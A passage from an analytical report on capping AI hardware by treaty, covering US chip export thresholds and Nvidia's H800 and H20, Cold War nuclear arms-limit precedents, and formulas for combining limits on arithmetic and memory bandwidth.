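TPP, the first new parameter, kept the old arithmetic threshold of 4,800 but defined the calculation more precisely. Companies had complained that the 2022 rule didn't define an "operation", and the Bureau of Industry and Security agreed that the calculation was ambiguous. The bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) defines the second parameter, performance density, as TPP divided by the area of the chip's processing silicon in square millimeters. The area includes only processor dies (the pieces of silicon that do the calculating) made with three-dimensional transistors, so attaching more memory doesn't lower the density.

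Density matters because a buyer can replace one large chip with several small ones. The H100 has a TPP of 15,840 and a die area of 814 square millimeters, so its density, TPP divided by area, is 19.5. If it were cut into four equal chips, each would have a TPP of 3,960, below the 4,800 threshold, yet the four together would match the original. But each would have a quarter of the area, so its density would still be 19.5. A density limit therefore covers the small chips as well as the large one.

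For chips meant for data centers, the two parameters work together as follows:

| TPP | Free of the rule | Seller must notify the bureau | License needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Below 1,600 | Any density | – | – |
| 1,600 to 2,400 | Density below 3.2 | 3.2 to 5.92 | 5.92 or more |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | Density below 1.6 | 1.6 to 5.92 | 5.92 or more |
| 4,800 or more | – | – | Any density |

After a notification, the government had 25 days to decide whether the sale could go ahead or needed a license. The rule sensibly covers dense chips only if their total processing performance is also at least 1,600. This excludes phone processors, which can be dense without being powerful.

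The H800, with a TPP of 15,840, now needed a license. Nvidia's next chip for China was the H20, a cut-down version built on the same 814-square-millimeter die. Its TPP is 2,368, so its density is 2.9, which places it in the second row of the table. Its TPP is 1.3% below 2,400, where the stricter density limit of 1.6 begins, and its density is 9% below 3.2. At a TPP of 2,400, the same die would have had a density of 2.95, far above the stricter limit. Nvidia therefore kept almost all the arithmetic that the rule left unrestricted for a die of this size.

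The density limit did make arithmetic harder to assemble, since matching one H100 takes 6.7 H20s, each with a full-sized die from the same kind of advanced factory. But the corrected rule allowed a new substitution in place of the one it stopped. Nvidia could put as much memory as it liked around the weakened processor, and it could restore the links to full speed because interconnect no longer counted.

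The two rules failed for different reasons. The 2022 rule covered two dimensions but joined them with "and" when it needed "or". The 2023 rule used "or" between its main conditions, but total processing performance and performance density both measure arithmetic, so it still limited only one of the dimensions a joint cap would cover.

Changing only "and" to "or" in the 2022 rule would have caught both chips, because the H800 exceeds the arithmetic threshold and the H20 exceeds the interconnect threshold. Nvidia could presumably have responded with a chip with little arithmetic, slow links and a lot of memory. Such a chip would still have been useful for running models small enough to fit on one chip, but much less useful for large models that need many chips.

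The 2023 rule also exempted chips with a TPP below 4,800 that were not designed or marketed for data centers, which protected ordinary gaming hardware. The exemption works tolerably when an American regulator can examine an American company's plans and advertising, but in a treaty each government would describe the purpose of its own chips.

### Memory enters the rules

In December 2024, the bureau restricted HBM itself. It set a threshold of 2 GB/s per square millimeter for memory bandwidth density, which is a memory stack's bandwidth divided by the area the stack covers. This was low for current products such as the H100. *NVIDIA Hopper GPU Architecture and H100 Accelerator Announced* describes five active stacks with 5,120 data lines between them, each line carrying 4.8 gigabits per second, which gives each stack 614 GB/s. To stay under the threshold, such a stack would have to cover 307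 square millimeters, over a third of the area of the H100's processor. Real stacks are much smaller, since six of them fit beside that processor in one package.

The restriction applied to HBM sold on its own but, as IFP pointed out, not to HBM already attached to a processor. Huawei could therefore no longer buy the stacks it needed for its own chips, while other Chinese companies could still buy the same kind of memory inside an H20. IFP suggested that the bureau either restrict data-center chips containing memory that would need a license if sold separately, or add memory bandwidth to the properties it measures. The first option would reuse existing definitions, and the second would be easier to adjust as chips improved.

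The US government first restricted the H20 by letter. NVIDIA (2025) disclosed that it had learned on April 9, 2025, that it needed a license to sell China the H20 and any other chip achieving the H20's "memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof". The stated concern was that buyers might use the chips in a supercomputer in China. The description of the restricted chips didn't mention arithmetic, and it included memory bandwidth even though the 2022 rule had expressly left connections to memory out of its bandwidth count.

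The letter's wording is close to an "or" rule, but "combination thereof" is hard to apply. A chip with 3.9 TB/s of memory bandwidth and 850 GB/s of interconnect falls slightly short of the H20 on both, and it is unclear from the phrase whether such a chip needs a license. This vagueness might have helped the government, because a company can't design a product to fall just below a threshold it can't identify. Nvidia could also ask officials what they meant, whereas two rival governments would be more likely to read the phrase in their own favor.

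In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) added a numerical threshold for memory bandwidth. Officials now review license applications for China case by case, rather than presuming denial, if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. A chip that reaches either ceiling still faces the presumption of denial, so the rule has the form a joint cap needs, applied to two dimensions.

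The applicant has to declare five specifications: TPP, total memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, the capacity of the memory in the chip's package, and peak power. These match the five hardware dimensions, but only TPP and total memory bandwidth have ceilings. Memory capacity can vary widely among chips that qualify. The rule gives two examples, Nvidia's H200, with 141 GB, and AMD's MI325X, with 256 GB.

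The definition of memory bandwidth shows how hard it is to separate memory from interconnect. It covers traffic to all of a chip's working memory, inside or outside the package, except memory the processor reaches remotely over its interconnect, if the applicant has already included that traffic under interconnect bandwidth. All traffic is therefore counted, but only memory bandwidth has a ceiling. A designer could stay under it by putting extra memory at the far end of a fast link. Officials would see the high interconnect figure in the application and could refuse the license, but the chip would comply with a treaty that relied on fixed ceilings and left interconnect uncapped.

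Other conditions in the 2026 rule make it harder to tailor a chip to the thresholds. The chip must have been on sale in the United States when the bureau published the rule, and the applicant has to explain any later change in its specifications. Exports of the chip to China, measured in TPP, also can't exceed half of what American customers have bought. A future chip made only for China, like the H800 or H20, would have no American sales, so it would fail even if its specifications were below both ceilings.

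The latest change, in November 2026, concerns remote use of chips. It is meant to stop companies from avoiding the restrictions by using data centers in third countries, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). None of the main changes listed in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) alters the performance thresholds for individual chips. The new limit on data centers uses total TPP, so it counts only arithmetic.

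### One die under every rule

The H100, H800, H20 and H200 all use the same basic processor die, with different amounts of arithmetic, memory and interconnect. The next table applies each set of thresholds to all four versions, including some that weren't on sale at the time. The row marked "illustrative" is a calculation and was never a rule.

| | H100 | H800 | H20 | H200 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
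| TPP | 15,840 | 15,840 | 2,368 | 15,840 |
| Performance density | 19.5 | 19.5 | 2.9 | 19.5 |
| Links between chips (GB/s) | 900 | 400 | 900 | 900 |
| Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | 3,350 | 3,350 | 4,000 | 4,800 |
| October 2022 rule | License | Free | Free | License |
| Illustrative: 2022 thresholds joined by "or" | License | License | License | License |
| October 2023 rule | License | License | Free | License |
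| After the April 2025 letter | License | License | License | License |
| Below both January 2026 ceilings? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The H20 did not need a license under the 2022 or 2023 rules because its arithmetic performance was low. It needed one only once the government considered its memory and interconnect. The H800 became restricted when the government stopped counting interconnect bandwidth, the one property on which it was weak.

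The last row shows that a rule can cap both TPP and memory bandwidth and still allow a party a lot of hardware if the ceilings are high. All four chips are below both of the 2026 ceilings, including the H100, which the government set out to keep from China in 2022. The H200 has about three-quarters of both the permitted TPP and the permitted memory bandwidth.

### Were the H800 and H20 loopholes?

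These chips are loopholes only if regulators wanted to prevent them. A threshold also marks what companies may sell, so chipmakers can reasonably argue that a product below it is the intended result. CSET describes the chips that Nvidia designed around the 2022 rule as legally developed. Kendler, the official in charge of export administration, said in *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler* (2022) that the government had drawn the rule narrowly to have the "least possible impact on commercial activity".

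The wording of the regulations gives this argument some support. They have a separate category for less powerful chips, which affects exports to countries such as Iran and North Korea. It covers chips that reach either 8 trillion operations per second or 150 GB/s of bandwidth to other chips. Since the bureau used "or" for these two properties here, it probably chose "and" deliberately in the stricter category.

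The argument is weaker for the H800 than for the H20. Kendler also said the government's goal was to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips, and the H800, which had all of the H100's arithmetic, did little for that goal. A year later, the bureau presented its new rule as a way to close loopholes.

The H20 better fits the idea of an intended product. The 2023 rule mainly targeted training, for which the H20 is a poor chip, and developers' reliance on inference grew later. Officials limited the property that seemed to matter most when they wrote the rule.

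Trade policy explains some of the later changes. The April 2025 restrictions also covered AMD's MI308, and Nvidia expected a $5.5 billion charge, according to Fortune (2025). In late July, the government signaled that it might allow H20 sales as part of a trade truce with China, Fortune (2025) reported in August. The H20's specifications did not change between April and July, so no technical discovery about substitution can explain the reversal.

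The January 2026 rule also loosened the restrictions while adding a dimension. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that the recent policy changes could shrink the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6-fold to 3.54-fold. Several of the rule's conditions protect the supply of chips to American customers and are unrelated to substitution, so the clearest evidence of substitution comes from the October 2023 change. The bureau had found that chips outside its rule were nearly as good for training as controlled ones, and it removed from the rule the property that had exempted them.

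### From export rules to a treaty

The United States wrote these rules and could correct them on its own. It replaced the 2022 thresholds after a year and stopped H20 sales with a letter. Under a treaty, closing a gap would normally require the agreement of the party benefiting from it. The treaty would therefore need either ceilings that were right from the start or a procedure for changing them that neither side could easily block.

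Slow revision also gives a party time to prepare. IFP reports that H800s were on the market for nearly seven months before the government blocked them. Plans to restrict HBM leaked almost six months early, and Huawei stockpiled a year's supply. The bureau defended acting quickly in 2022 by arguing that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment. Treaty negotiators could not surprise the other side with a new ceiling.

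Chip designers would also have different incentives under a treaty. Nvidia wanted to sell to China without giving up its main business, so it modified chips it already made. A government planning for a long-lasting treaty could pay for a new chip designed around the ceilings. That could lead to more extreme substitution than in the H20, but only if the country had the factories and memory supply to make the chip in quantity.

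A treaty that capped totals would not need some features of the export rules, such as the performance density threshold. That threshold exists because a per-chip limit ignores how many chips a buyer has. If the treaty counted the combined TPP of every chip, a party would gain nothing by dividing one large chip into four small ones.

The export rules also restrict only one side's purchases, so they show what the United States was willing to let China buy but not which ceilings it would accept on its own hardware.

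## How did nuclear treaties respond when limits on launchers led to more warheads?

In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union made the first of a series of agreements limiting their nuclear forces. It capped missile launchers, and over the next two decades both sides put many more warheads on the missiles they were allowed. Later treaties, some of them with Russia, added ceilings on warheads, particular kinds of missile and the weight that missiles could carry. START I, from 1991, capped several properties of the same missiles at once, which makes it the nearest precedent for a joint cap on AI hardware.

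A launcher is the equipment that fires a missile, such as an underground silo or a submarine tube. A warhead is the nuclear explosive the missile delivers. Early missiles usually carried one warhead, but a missile with MIRVs (multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles) carries several and releases them toward separate targets. Throw-weight measures what a missile can lift. The SALT II treaty (Federation of American Scientists, *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet*) defines it as the combined weight of the warheads in their reentry vehicles, the device that aims and releases them, and any decoys. A missile with more throw-weight can carry more warheads or heavier ones.

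### The launcher freeze of 1972

The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) produced a five-year Interim Agreement, which President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed in May 1972. Aerospace Corporation's *Interim Agreement* (2021) gives the numbers:

| | United States | Soviet Union |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Land-based launchers in 1972 | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Submarine launchers in 1972 | 656 | 740 |
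| Total | 1,710 | 2,358 |
| Most submarine launchers allowed | 710 | 950 |
| Most modern missile submarines allowed | 44 | 62 |

Neither side could start building new land-based silos. To go above its 1972 number of submarine launchers, a side had to dismantle one older launcher for each new one.

The agreement set no limit on bombers, mobile land-based launchers or warheads. Article IV expressly allowed both sides to modernize and replace their missiles (Federation of American Scientists, *Interim Agreement*). A side could therefore replace a single-warhead missile in a silo with one carrying MIRVs and still have one launcher. By the time of SALT II in 1979, the American Minuteman III carried three warheads. The Soviet Union had tested three types of land-based missile with four, six and ten warheads, and a submarine missile with seven.

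In the data that the two governments prepared for START I, American missiles were counted as carrying 8,210 warheads in September 1990 and Soviet missiles 9,416, according to the US government's commentary on the treaty, *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Treaty Text* (Federation of American Scientists). Dividing these warheads by the total number of missiles and bombers gives 3.7 for the United States and 3.8 for the Soviet Union, so the average per missile was higher. Some of the growth in warheads per launcher came in the 1980s, but the American average was already above one in 1972.

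The largest Soviet missiles are the clearest case, because SALT I barred the Soviet Union from building more launchers for them. In 1990 it had 308 of these heavy missiles, which counted as 3,080 warheads, or ten per missile.

### Did the launcher limit cause the growth?

MIRVs predate the freeze, so the two sides did not invent them to get around it. Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I* notes that the United States had added no launchers since 1967 and was already equipping its missiles with MIRVs before the agreement. An American briefing paper from the month of the signing, *Special SALT BriefNotes MAY 1972* (1972), describes MIRVs for the Poseidon missile as the only active US submarine missile program when the talks began. The freeze therefore prohibited the United States from adding launchers, which it had stopped doing five years earlier.

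MIRVs had a different purpose at first. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I Interim Agreement Fact Sheet* (2022) links the American program to Soviet missile defenses, which more warheads could overwhelm.

This last point can also support the opposite view. Nixon and Brezhnev signed a second treaty on the same day, which limited each side to two missile-defense sites with 100 launchers at each, according to the encyclopedia entry *SALT Treaties*. That largely removed the original reason for MIRVs, yet both governments kept adding them. With launchers frozen and defenses small, MIRVs were the obvious legal way to threaten more targets.

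The freeze is a more plausible cause of warhead growth on the Soviet side, where it did stop some launchers from being built. The briefing paper estimated that the Soviet Union was building eight or nine missile submarines a year and could have had 80 to 85 within five years, with more than 1,000 missiles. The agreement held it to 62 submarines and 950 missiles. If the estimate was about right, the freeze prevented more than 50 submarine missiles, plus any extra land-based ones, though the paper concedes that the Soviet Union may not have planned any of the latter. MIRVs on the 308 heavy missiles alone added 2,772 warheads, far more than the Soviet Union needed to make up for the missing launchers. The wish to match American MIRVs explains this increase at least as well as the freeze does.

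The launcher limit therefore mostly failed to stop a buildup that was coming anyway, though it may have pushed some Soviet spending toward warheads. A cap on one property of AI hardware is still worth having if it only fails to prevent growth in another, but it can do harm if it causes that growth.

The agreement probably left out MIRVs deliberately. It gave the Soviet Union 38% more missile launchers than the United States, and the American lead in MIRVs and in bombers, which the agreement also left out, made that easier to accept. A country may agree to a lower cap on one dimension partly because it keeps an advantage on another that is uncapped.

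### Larger missiles in the same silos

A side could also fit a larger missile into an existing launcher. SALT I included two measures to prevent this, but both relied on loosely defined terms.

First, the parties agreed not to increase the dimensions of their silos "significantly", which they took to mean by more than 10–15%. But a silo is roughly a cylinder, so the gain in volume depends on which dimension grows:

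- 15% deeper gives 15% more volume.
- 15% wider gives 1.15² = 1.32, or 32% more.
- 15% deeper and wider gives 1.15³ = 1.52, or 52% more.

SALT II replaced this with a 32% limit on increases in internal volume, which matches the second case, and let each side choose how to use the increase.

The second safeguard banned the conversion of launchers for light missiles into launchers for heavy ones, but the parties did not agree on what "heavy" meant. On the day of the signing, the American negotiator, Ambassador Smith, could only state that the United States would apply the word to any missile significantly larger than the largest light one then in service. SALT II later defined heavy missiles by launch weight and throw-weight. But it set the limit at the heaviest light missile that either side had deployed by 1979, so it accepted any increase in the size of light missiles since 1972.

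### Vladivostok and SALT II

In November 1974, President Ford and Brezhnev met at Vladivostok and agreed on the outline of a longer-lasting treaty. According to an official-style history hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, each side could have 2,400 delivery vehicles, of which no more than 1,320 could have MIRVs. Delivery vehicles now included heavy bombers as well as missile launchers. The totals were equal, unlike those of 1972.

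SALT II, which President Carter and Brezhnev signed in June 1979, set further ceilings within these. The treaty doesn't give a reason for each number, so the reasons in the last column below are inferred from what each ceiling covers.

| What SALT II capped | Ceiling | Substitution it restricted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missile launchers, heavy bombers and air-launched ballistic missiles | 2,400, then 2,250 | Bombers in place of missiles |
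| Within that, MIRVed missiles and bombers with long-range cruise missiles | 1,320 | Vehicles with many weapons in place of vehicles with few |
| Within that, MIRVed missiles | 1,200 | MIRVed missiles in place of cruise-missile bombers |
| Within that, land-based MIRVed missiles | 820 | Land-based MIRVed missiles in place of submarine ones |
| Warheads on each existing type of land-based missile | The most already tested | More warheads on each missile |
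| Warheads on one permitted new land-based type | 10 | More warheads through a new design |
| Warheads on each submarine missile | 14 | More warheads at sea |
| Long-range cruise missiles per bomber | 28 on average | More weapons on each bomber |

A sublimit is a lower ceiling on one category within a larger total. The four totals at the top of the table are nested this way, and within each one a side could choose its own mix.

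SALT II limited the number of warheads per missile, which SALT I had not done, but the limits were generous. A side that put all 1,200 of its permitted MIRVed missiles on submarines, with 14 warheads each, could have had 16,800 warheads on those missiles, though nobody planned such a force. Without the MIRV sublimits, the same calculation for 2,250 missiles gives 31,500. Each side's actual total in 1990 was well below 16,800, so SALT II's ceilings left a lot of room for growth.

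The treaty also barred each side from fitting an existing type of MIRVed land-based missile with warheads lighter than the lightest it had already tested on that type. Without this rule, a side could have developed smaller warheads, kept to the permitted number, and had room on each missile to add more when the treaty ended.

Because satellites can't see how many warheads are inside a missile, SALT II counted missiles by type. Once a side had tested a type of missile with MIRVs, every missile of that type counted as MIRVed, even if it carried a single warhead. This overcounted some missiles but avoided disputes about what each one carried. The United States had tested the Minuteman III with seven warheads but deployed it with no more than three, so it promised not to test or deploy it with more than three during the treaty.

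Each extra ceiling created another boundary to argue about. After Vladivostok, disputes over two weapons on the edge of the categories held up the talks for years. These were the cruise missile and a Soviet bomber known in the United States as the Backfire, which might or might not have counted as a "heavy" bomber.

SALT II never formally took effect. Carter asked the Senate to delay its vote in January 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Both governments said they would observe the limits anyway, but President Reagan accused the Soviet Union of violations and abandoned the policy in May 1986.

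### START I capped several properties together

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I), signed in July 1991, was the first of these agreements to require deep cuts and the first to put a ceiling on the total number of warheads. The US government's commentary gives the 1990 totals and the percentage cuts:

| | US in 1990 | USSR in 1990 | Ceiling | US cut | Soviet cut |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
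| Delivery vehicles | 2,246 | 2,500 | 1,600 | 29% | 36% |
| Warheads | 10,563 | 10,271 | 6,000 | 43% | 42% |
| Warheads on missiles | 8,210 | 9,416 | 4,900 | 40% | 48% |
| Heavy missiles | 0 | 308 | 154 | none | 50% |
| Warheads on heavy missiles | 0 | 3,080 | 1,540 | none | 50% |
| Throw-weight (metric tons) | 2,361 | 6,626 | 3,600 | none | 46% |

A further sublimit allowed 1,100 warheads on mobile land-based missiles. Neither side had reached it, so it only restricted future growth.

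The commentary explains how each ceiling works but mostly not why the negotiators wanted it. The likely purposes follow from what would happen without it:

- Without the 4,900 limit, a side could have moved all 6,000 warheads onto missiles, which arrive much faster than bombers. The limit meant that anyone who wanted the full 6,000 had to assign at least 1,100 to bombers.
- Without the mobile limit, a side could have moved warheads from silos to launchers that are hard to find. The United States had wanted to ban mobile launchers in 1972 because they were difficult to verify.
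- The two limits on heavy missiles work as a pair. Halving the number of missiles would have achieved less if the Soviet Union could have put 20 warheads on each of the rest.
- The throw-weight limit restricted the capacity to add warheads later, whatever the missiles carried at the time.

In 1990, the United States and the Soviet Union had similar numbers of missile warheads, but the Soviet Union had 0.70 tons of throw-weight for each one and the United States had 0.29. The United States cared about throw-weight because a treaty that limited only warheads would have left the Soviet Union with missiles that could lift much more than they were carrying. The throw-weight ceiling of 3,600 tons applied to both sides, but the United States could have increased its throw-weight by half and still complied.

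### Warheads as a unit of account

For its limit of 6,000 warheads, START I assigned a number to each type of missile and bomber and added up those numbers instead of counting physical warheads. The commentary calls a warhead in this sense "a unit of account".

For existing missiles, the two governments agreed on the number. For a new type, it was the largest number of warheads that the owner had released, or gone through the motions of releasing, in a test flight. That left an opening, since an owner could test a large missile with only two warheads and declare it as a two-warhead missile. START I dealt with this through a minimum known as the 40 percent rule:

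minimum warheads = 40% of the missile's throw-weight ÷ weight of the lightest warhead tested on it, rounded down

In the commentary's example, a missile has a throw-weight of 1,100 kilograms and its lightest warhead weighs 100 kilograms. Forty percent of the throw-weight is 440 kilograms, enough for 4.4 of these warheads, so the treaty counts the missile as having at least four. Modern missiles use about half of their throw-weight for warheads, but the Soviet Union insisted on 40% because some of its designs were less efficient and it didn't want the treaty to count warheads those missiles couldn't carry.

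START I counted fewer weapons on bombers than they could carry. Each of the first 150 American bombers equipped with long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as 10 warheads but could carry up to 20. Each of the first 180 such Soviet bombers counted as eight and could carry up to 16. This allowed each side about 1,500 uncounted weapons. Bombers with other nuclear weapons counted as one warhead each, however many bombs they held. This undercounting encouraged a shift from missiles to bombers, although the treaty discouraged some other substitutions.

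A side could also reduce the count by taking warheads off existing missiles, but only by 1,250 in total, because it might later put them back. If it removed more than two warheads from a missile, it generally had to destroy the platform that held them and install a smaller one. This rule was weak because the treaty didn't define the platform or provide a way to check that a side had destroyed it.

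### New START's three limits

New START, which took effect in 2011, dropped most of these layers. Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* lists three central limits for each side:

- 800 launchers and heavy bombers, whether or not they were deployed
- 700 deployed missiles and bombers
- 1,550 deployed warheads

New START had no separate ceilings for heavy missiles, mobile missiles or throw-weight. Each country could decide how to structure its forces within the overall limits, according to NTI's *New START Treaty*.

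The best explanation for the shorter list is a change in what the treaty counted. START I assigned each missile a number of warheads, while New START counted the warheads actually on it. Counting warheads directly reduced the need for indirect measures such as throw-weight, but it depended on inspectors being able to check individual missiles. New START's ceilings were also much lower, which made the remaining differences less threatening. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* puts the warhead limit 74% below START I's. At the ceilings, the average number of warheads per deployed vehicle fell from 3.75 under START I to 2.2.

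Bombers remained an exception. Each counted as one warhead regardless of its load, so the 1,550 still left out some weapons.

New START, the simpler treaty, did less than START I to limit what a side could do after leaving it. If a missile can hold more warheads than it carries, its owner can add them without building new missiles, a step known as uploading. New START limited deployed warheads, while START I also limited throw-weight, the total payload a side's missiles could carry.

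That gap became important when New START expired in February 2026, more than 50 years after SALT I, with nothing to replace it. President Trump had turned down a Russian offer to keep observing the central limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). By October, Balzer's *A Note on Uploading Nuclear Warheads* (2026) was arguing that the administration "would be right to upload warheads", which means adding them to existing missiles. The Arms Control Association's director, Daryl Kimball, wants the nuclear powers to promise not to do this and to freeze the size of their forces.

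China was never part of these treaties. The Associated Press's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) puts its arsenal at more than 600 warheads, compared with more than 5,000 each for the United States and Russia. Having a smaller arsenal gives China less reason to accept limits. In November 2026 the three countries' presidents agreed to a dialogue on nuclear risks, but the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) found no steps toward limits in their statement. The United States and China would therefore negotiate a hardware cap without ever having had a numerical arms treaty with each other.

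### From missiles to chips

A ceiling on the number of AI chips would have the same weakness as the launcher freeze. A party could replace each H20 with an H100 and get 6.7 times the arithmetic from the same number of chips. A ceiling on total TPP is closer to a warhead limit, because it limits the chips' combined arithmetic capacity. Memory and interconnect then need their own ceilings for the same reason that START I needed one for throw-weight. The comparison is loose, because throw-weight mattered mainly as room for more warheads, while memory is useful in itself.

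Negotiators may find START I's counting rules more useful than its numbers. If chips were counted by type, every chip of a given model would count at the highest performance anyone has measured for that model, even if the owner says it has slowed some of them down. The 40 percent rule could be adapted to set a minimum for chips that might be stronger than they appear. For example, if a treaty counted every chip built on the H100's die as at least 40% of an H100, an H20 would count as a TPP of 6,336 instead of 2,368. This would be reasonable only if the owner could restore the missing performance. If the manufacturer had disabled it permanently, the rule would overcount the chip. The Soviets raised the same objection to a higher percentage for missiles.

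SALT II also counted weapons "in reserve, in storage, or mothballed". A hardware treaty would need a similar rule, since a party could otherwise keep chips in a warehouse and install them when the agreement ended.

Other features of the nuclear treaties depended on missiles being few and owned by governments. START I covered at most 2,500 delivery vehicles on each side, whereas AI chips number in the millions, and most belong to companies that can resell them, move them or rent them to customers abroad. START I also counted each missile once it left the factory. The same rule would suit chips, but most advanced AI chips are made in Taiwan, which would not be a party to the agreement. The United States and the Soviet Union built their own missiles.

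Chips also change much faster than missiles. START I gave the two sides seven years to reach its final ceilings, and the Soviet Union had to eliminate at least 22 heavy missile launchers a year. Missiles changed so slowly that the treaty could list every existing type by name. If the arithmetic performance of Nvidia's data-center chips keeps doubling every 1.43 years, a new chip at the end of seven years would be about 30 times as fast as one at the start. By the time a hardware treaty with START I's timetable reached its final ceilings, most of the chips its negotiators had counted would be obsolete.

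## How can several limits be combined into one rule?

START I set a separate ceiling for each property. A hardware treaty could do the same, or it could use a formula to combine arithmetic, memory and the other dimensions into a composite index and cap only that. Either way, the quantities first need a common scale, because teraFLOP per second can't be added to gigabytes. The simplest method is to divide each quantity by a reference value. If the reference is a fleet of 1,000 H100s, a party with half that fleet's arithmetic and twice its memory bandwidth has x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 2.

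### Five possible rules

In this table, x₁ to xₙ are a fleet's scaled quantities, and w₁ to wₙ are weights that add up to 1.

| Rule | A fleet complies if | Substitution it allows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Joint cap | the largest x is at most 1 | None beyond any ceiling |
| Weighted sum | w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ ≤ 1 | A fixed amount of one dimension for each unit of another |
| Weighted geometric mean | x₁^w₁ × … × xₙ^wₙ ≤ 1 | Roughly a fixed percentage of one dimension for each 1% of another |
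| CES formula | (w₁x₁^r + … + wₙxₙ^r)^(1/r) ≤ 1 | Depends on r |
| Minimum | the smallest x is at most 1 | Any amount of everything else, if one dimension stays at or below 1 |

All five rules give 1 for the reference fleet, so they differ only for fleets with a different balance. Suppose there are two dimensions with equal weights. Under the weighted sum, a party with no arithmetic could have at most twice the reference memory bandwidth. The geometric mean sets no such maximum, so a party with a hundredth of the reference arithmetic could have 100 times the reference bandwidth. The minimum is looser still. The October 2022 export rule had this form, since it applied only when both of its conditions were met.

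CES stands for constant elasticity of substitution, and the other four rules are special cases of this formula. For any r below 1, the elasticity is 1 ÷ (1 − r). As r approaches 1, the elasticity becomes infinite and the formula becomes the weighted sum. As r approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, with an elasticity of 1. At r = −1 it is the harmonic mean, with an elasticity of one half. For very large negative r it approaches the minimum, and the elasticity approaches zero. When r is above 1, the formula counts unbalanced fleets more heavily than the weighted sum does, and for very large r it approaches the joint cap.

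### The H20 under each rule

The table shows how many H20s a party could hold if the cap were 1,000 H100s. An H20 has about 0.15 times the arithmetic of an H100 and 1.19 times the memory bandwidth. This illustrative calculation weights these two dimensions equally and leaves out the other three.

| Rule | One H20 counts as | H20s allowed | Their arithmetic (1,000 H100s = 1) | Their memory bandwidth (1,000 H100s = 1) |
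| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Joint cap (maximum) | 1.19 | 837 | 0.13 | 1.00 |
| CES, r = 2 | 0.85 | 1,175 | 0.18 | 1.40 |
| Weighted sum | 0.67 | 1,488 | 0.22 | 1.78 |
| Geometric mean | 0.42 | 2,366 | 0.35 | 2.83 |
| CES, r = −1 | 0.27 | 3,763 | 0.56 | 4.49 |
| Minimum | 0.15 | 6,689 | 1.00 | 7.99 |

The choice of formula changes the allowance eightfold, although nobody has changed the chip, the weights or the level of the cap.

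The formulas with the least substitution allow the most H20s. The minimum assumes that memory bandwidth is useless without arithmetic to match, so it doesn't count the H20's surplus bandwidth. If that assumption were true, 6,689 H20s would be no better than 1,000 H100s. But it is false for generating text, where the rule would allow nearly eight times the reference capacity.

### What a cap has to guarantee

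Let F(x) be the capability a party can get from a hardware fleet x, such as the number of users it can serve or the size of model it can train in a year. Let F* be the highest capability the other side can accept. A cap guarantees this limit only if F(x) ≤ F* for every fleet x the cap permits, because the party is free to build any of them.

It is fairly easy to check whether a joint cap is safe. More hardware never reduces a fleet's capability, F, so the most capable permitted fleet is the one that reaches every ceiling at once. If that fleet is safe, every other permitted fleet is safe too.

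How many ceilings a treaty needs depends on how well one dimension replaces another. These examples have two dimensions and F* = 1:

- With perfect complements, F is the smaller of x₁ and x₂. A ceiling of 1 on arithmetic is enough, because F can't exceed x₁ however much memory bandwidth a party adds. A second ceiling adds nothing.
- With perfect substitutes, F might be the average of x₁ and x₂. A ceiling on arithmetic alone guarantees nothing, because a party can keep adding memory bandwidth. With ceilings of 1 on both, the corner gives F = 1, which is just safe.

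Negotiators could easily get the second case wrong by setting the ceilings one at a time. Suppose a party now has x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.5. If memory bandwidth stayed the same, arithmetic could safely rise to 1.5, because the average would then be 1. Likewise, memory bandwidth could rise to 1.5 if arithmetic stayed the same. But a party that reached both ceilings would have F = 1.5, which is 50% over the limit.

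The dividing line between these extremes is an elasticity of 1. At or above it, no single ceiling can limit F, because enough of the other dimension can always compensate. Below it, a single ceiling works but has to be stricter. If F is the harmonic mean, for example, a party with x₁ = 0.5 can't exceed F = 1 even with unlimited memory bandwidth. A single job running fixed software has an elasticity below 1, so one strict ceiling could in principle contain it, but a whole country's elasticity may be 1 or higher.

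The joint cap can forbid safe fleets. If F is the average of the two dimensions, the 837 H20s the cap permits reach only F = 0.56, so their owner loses 44% of the capability that would have been safe. A composite index with the same formula as F would permit every safe fleet and no unsafe one. This is the best theoretical argument for an index, but the parties would have to know F and agree on it.

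F also differs between training, answering users and reinforcement learning, because they use hardware differently. With a joint cap, the parties can check the corner once for each use, but with an index they have to search all the mixes that the formula permits for the most dangerous fleet, which may differ for each use.

### Why weights stop working

Computer engineers faced the same problem when they wanted one score for ranking supercomputers. In *Composite Metrics for System Throughput in HPC*, McCalpin (2003) argued that such a score has to be built from times, not from an average of speeds. The method adds up the times for arithmetic, memory and communication, as in the roofline estimate without overlap. The score is then a weighted harmonic mean, which is the CES formula with r = −1. Like real machines, it shows diminishing returns, because faster memory can't shorten the time spent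 on arithmetic.

The weights in this score are the amounts of each kind of work, so they depend on the program rather than the machine. McCalpin, then at IBM, compared a cluster of smaller IBM computers with a single large one, using made-up but representative values for a program that simulates fluids. The ranking depended on the length of the messages the program sent between processors. With long messages, the cluster scored 45 and the large machine 23, while with short messages the same hardware scored 13 and 21.

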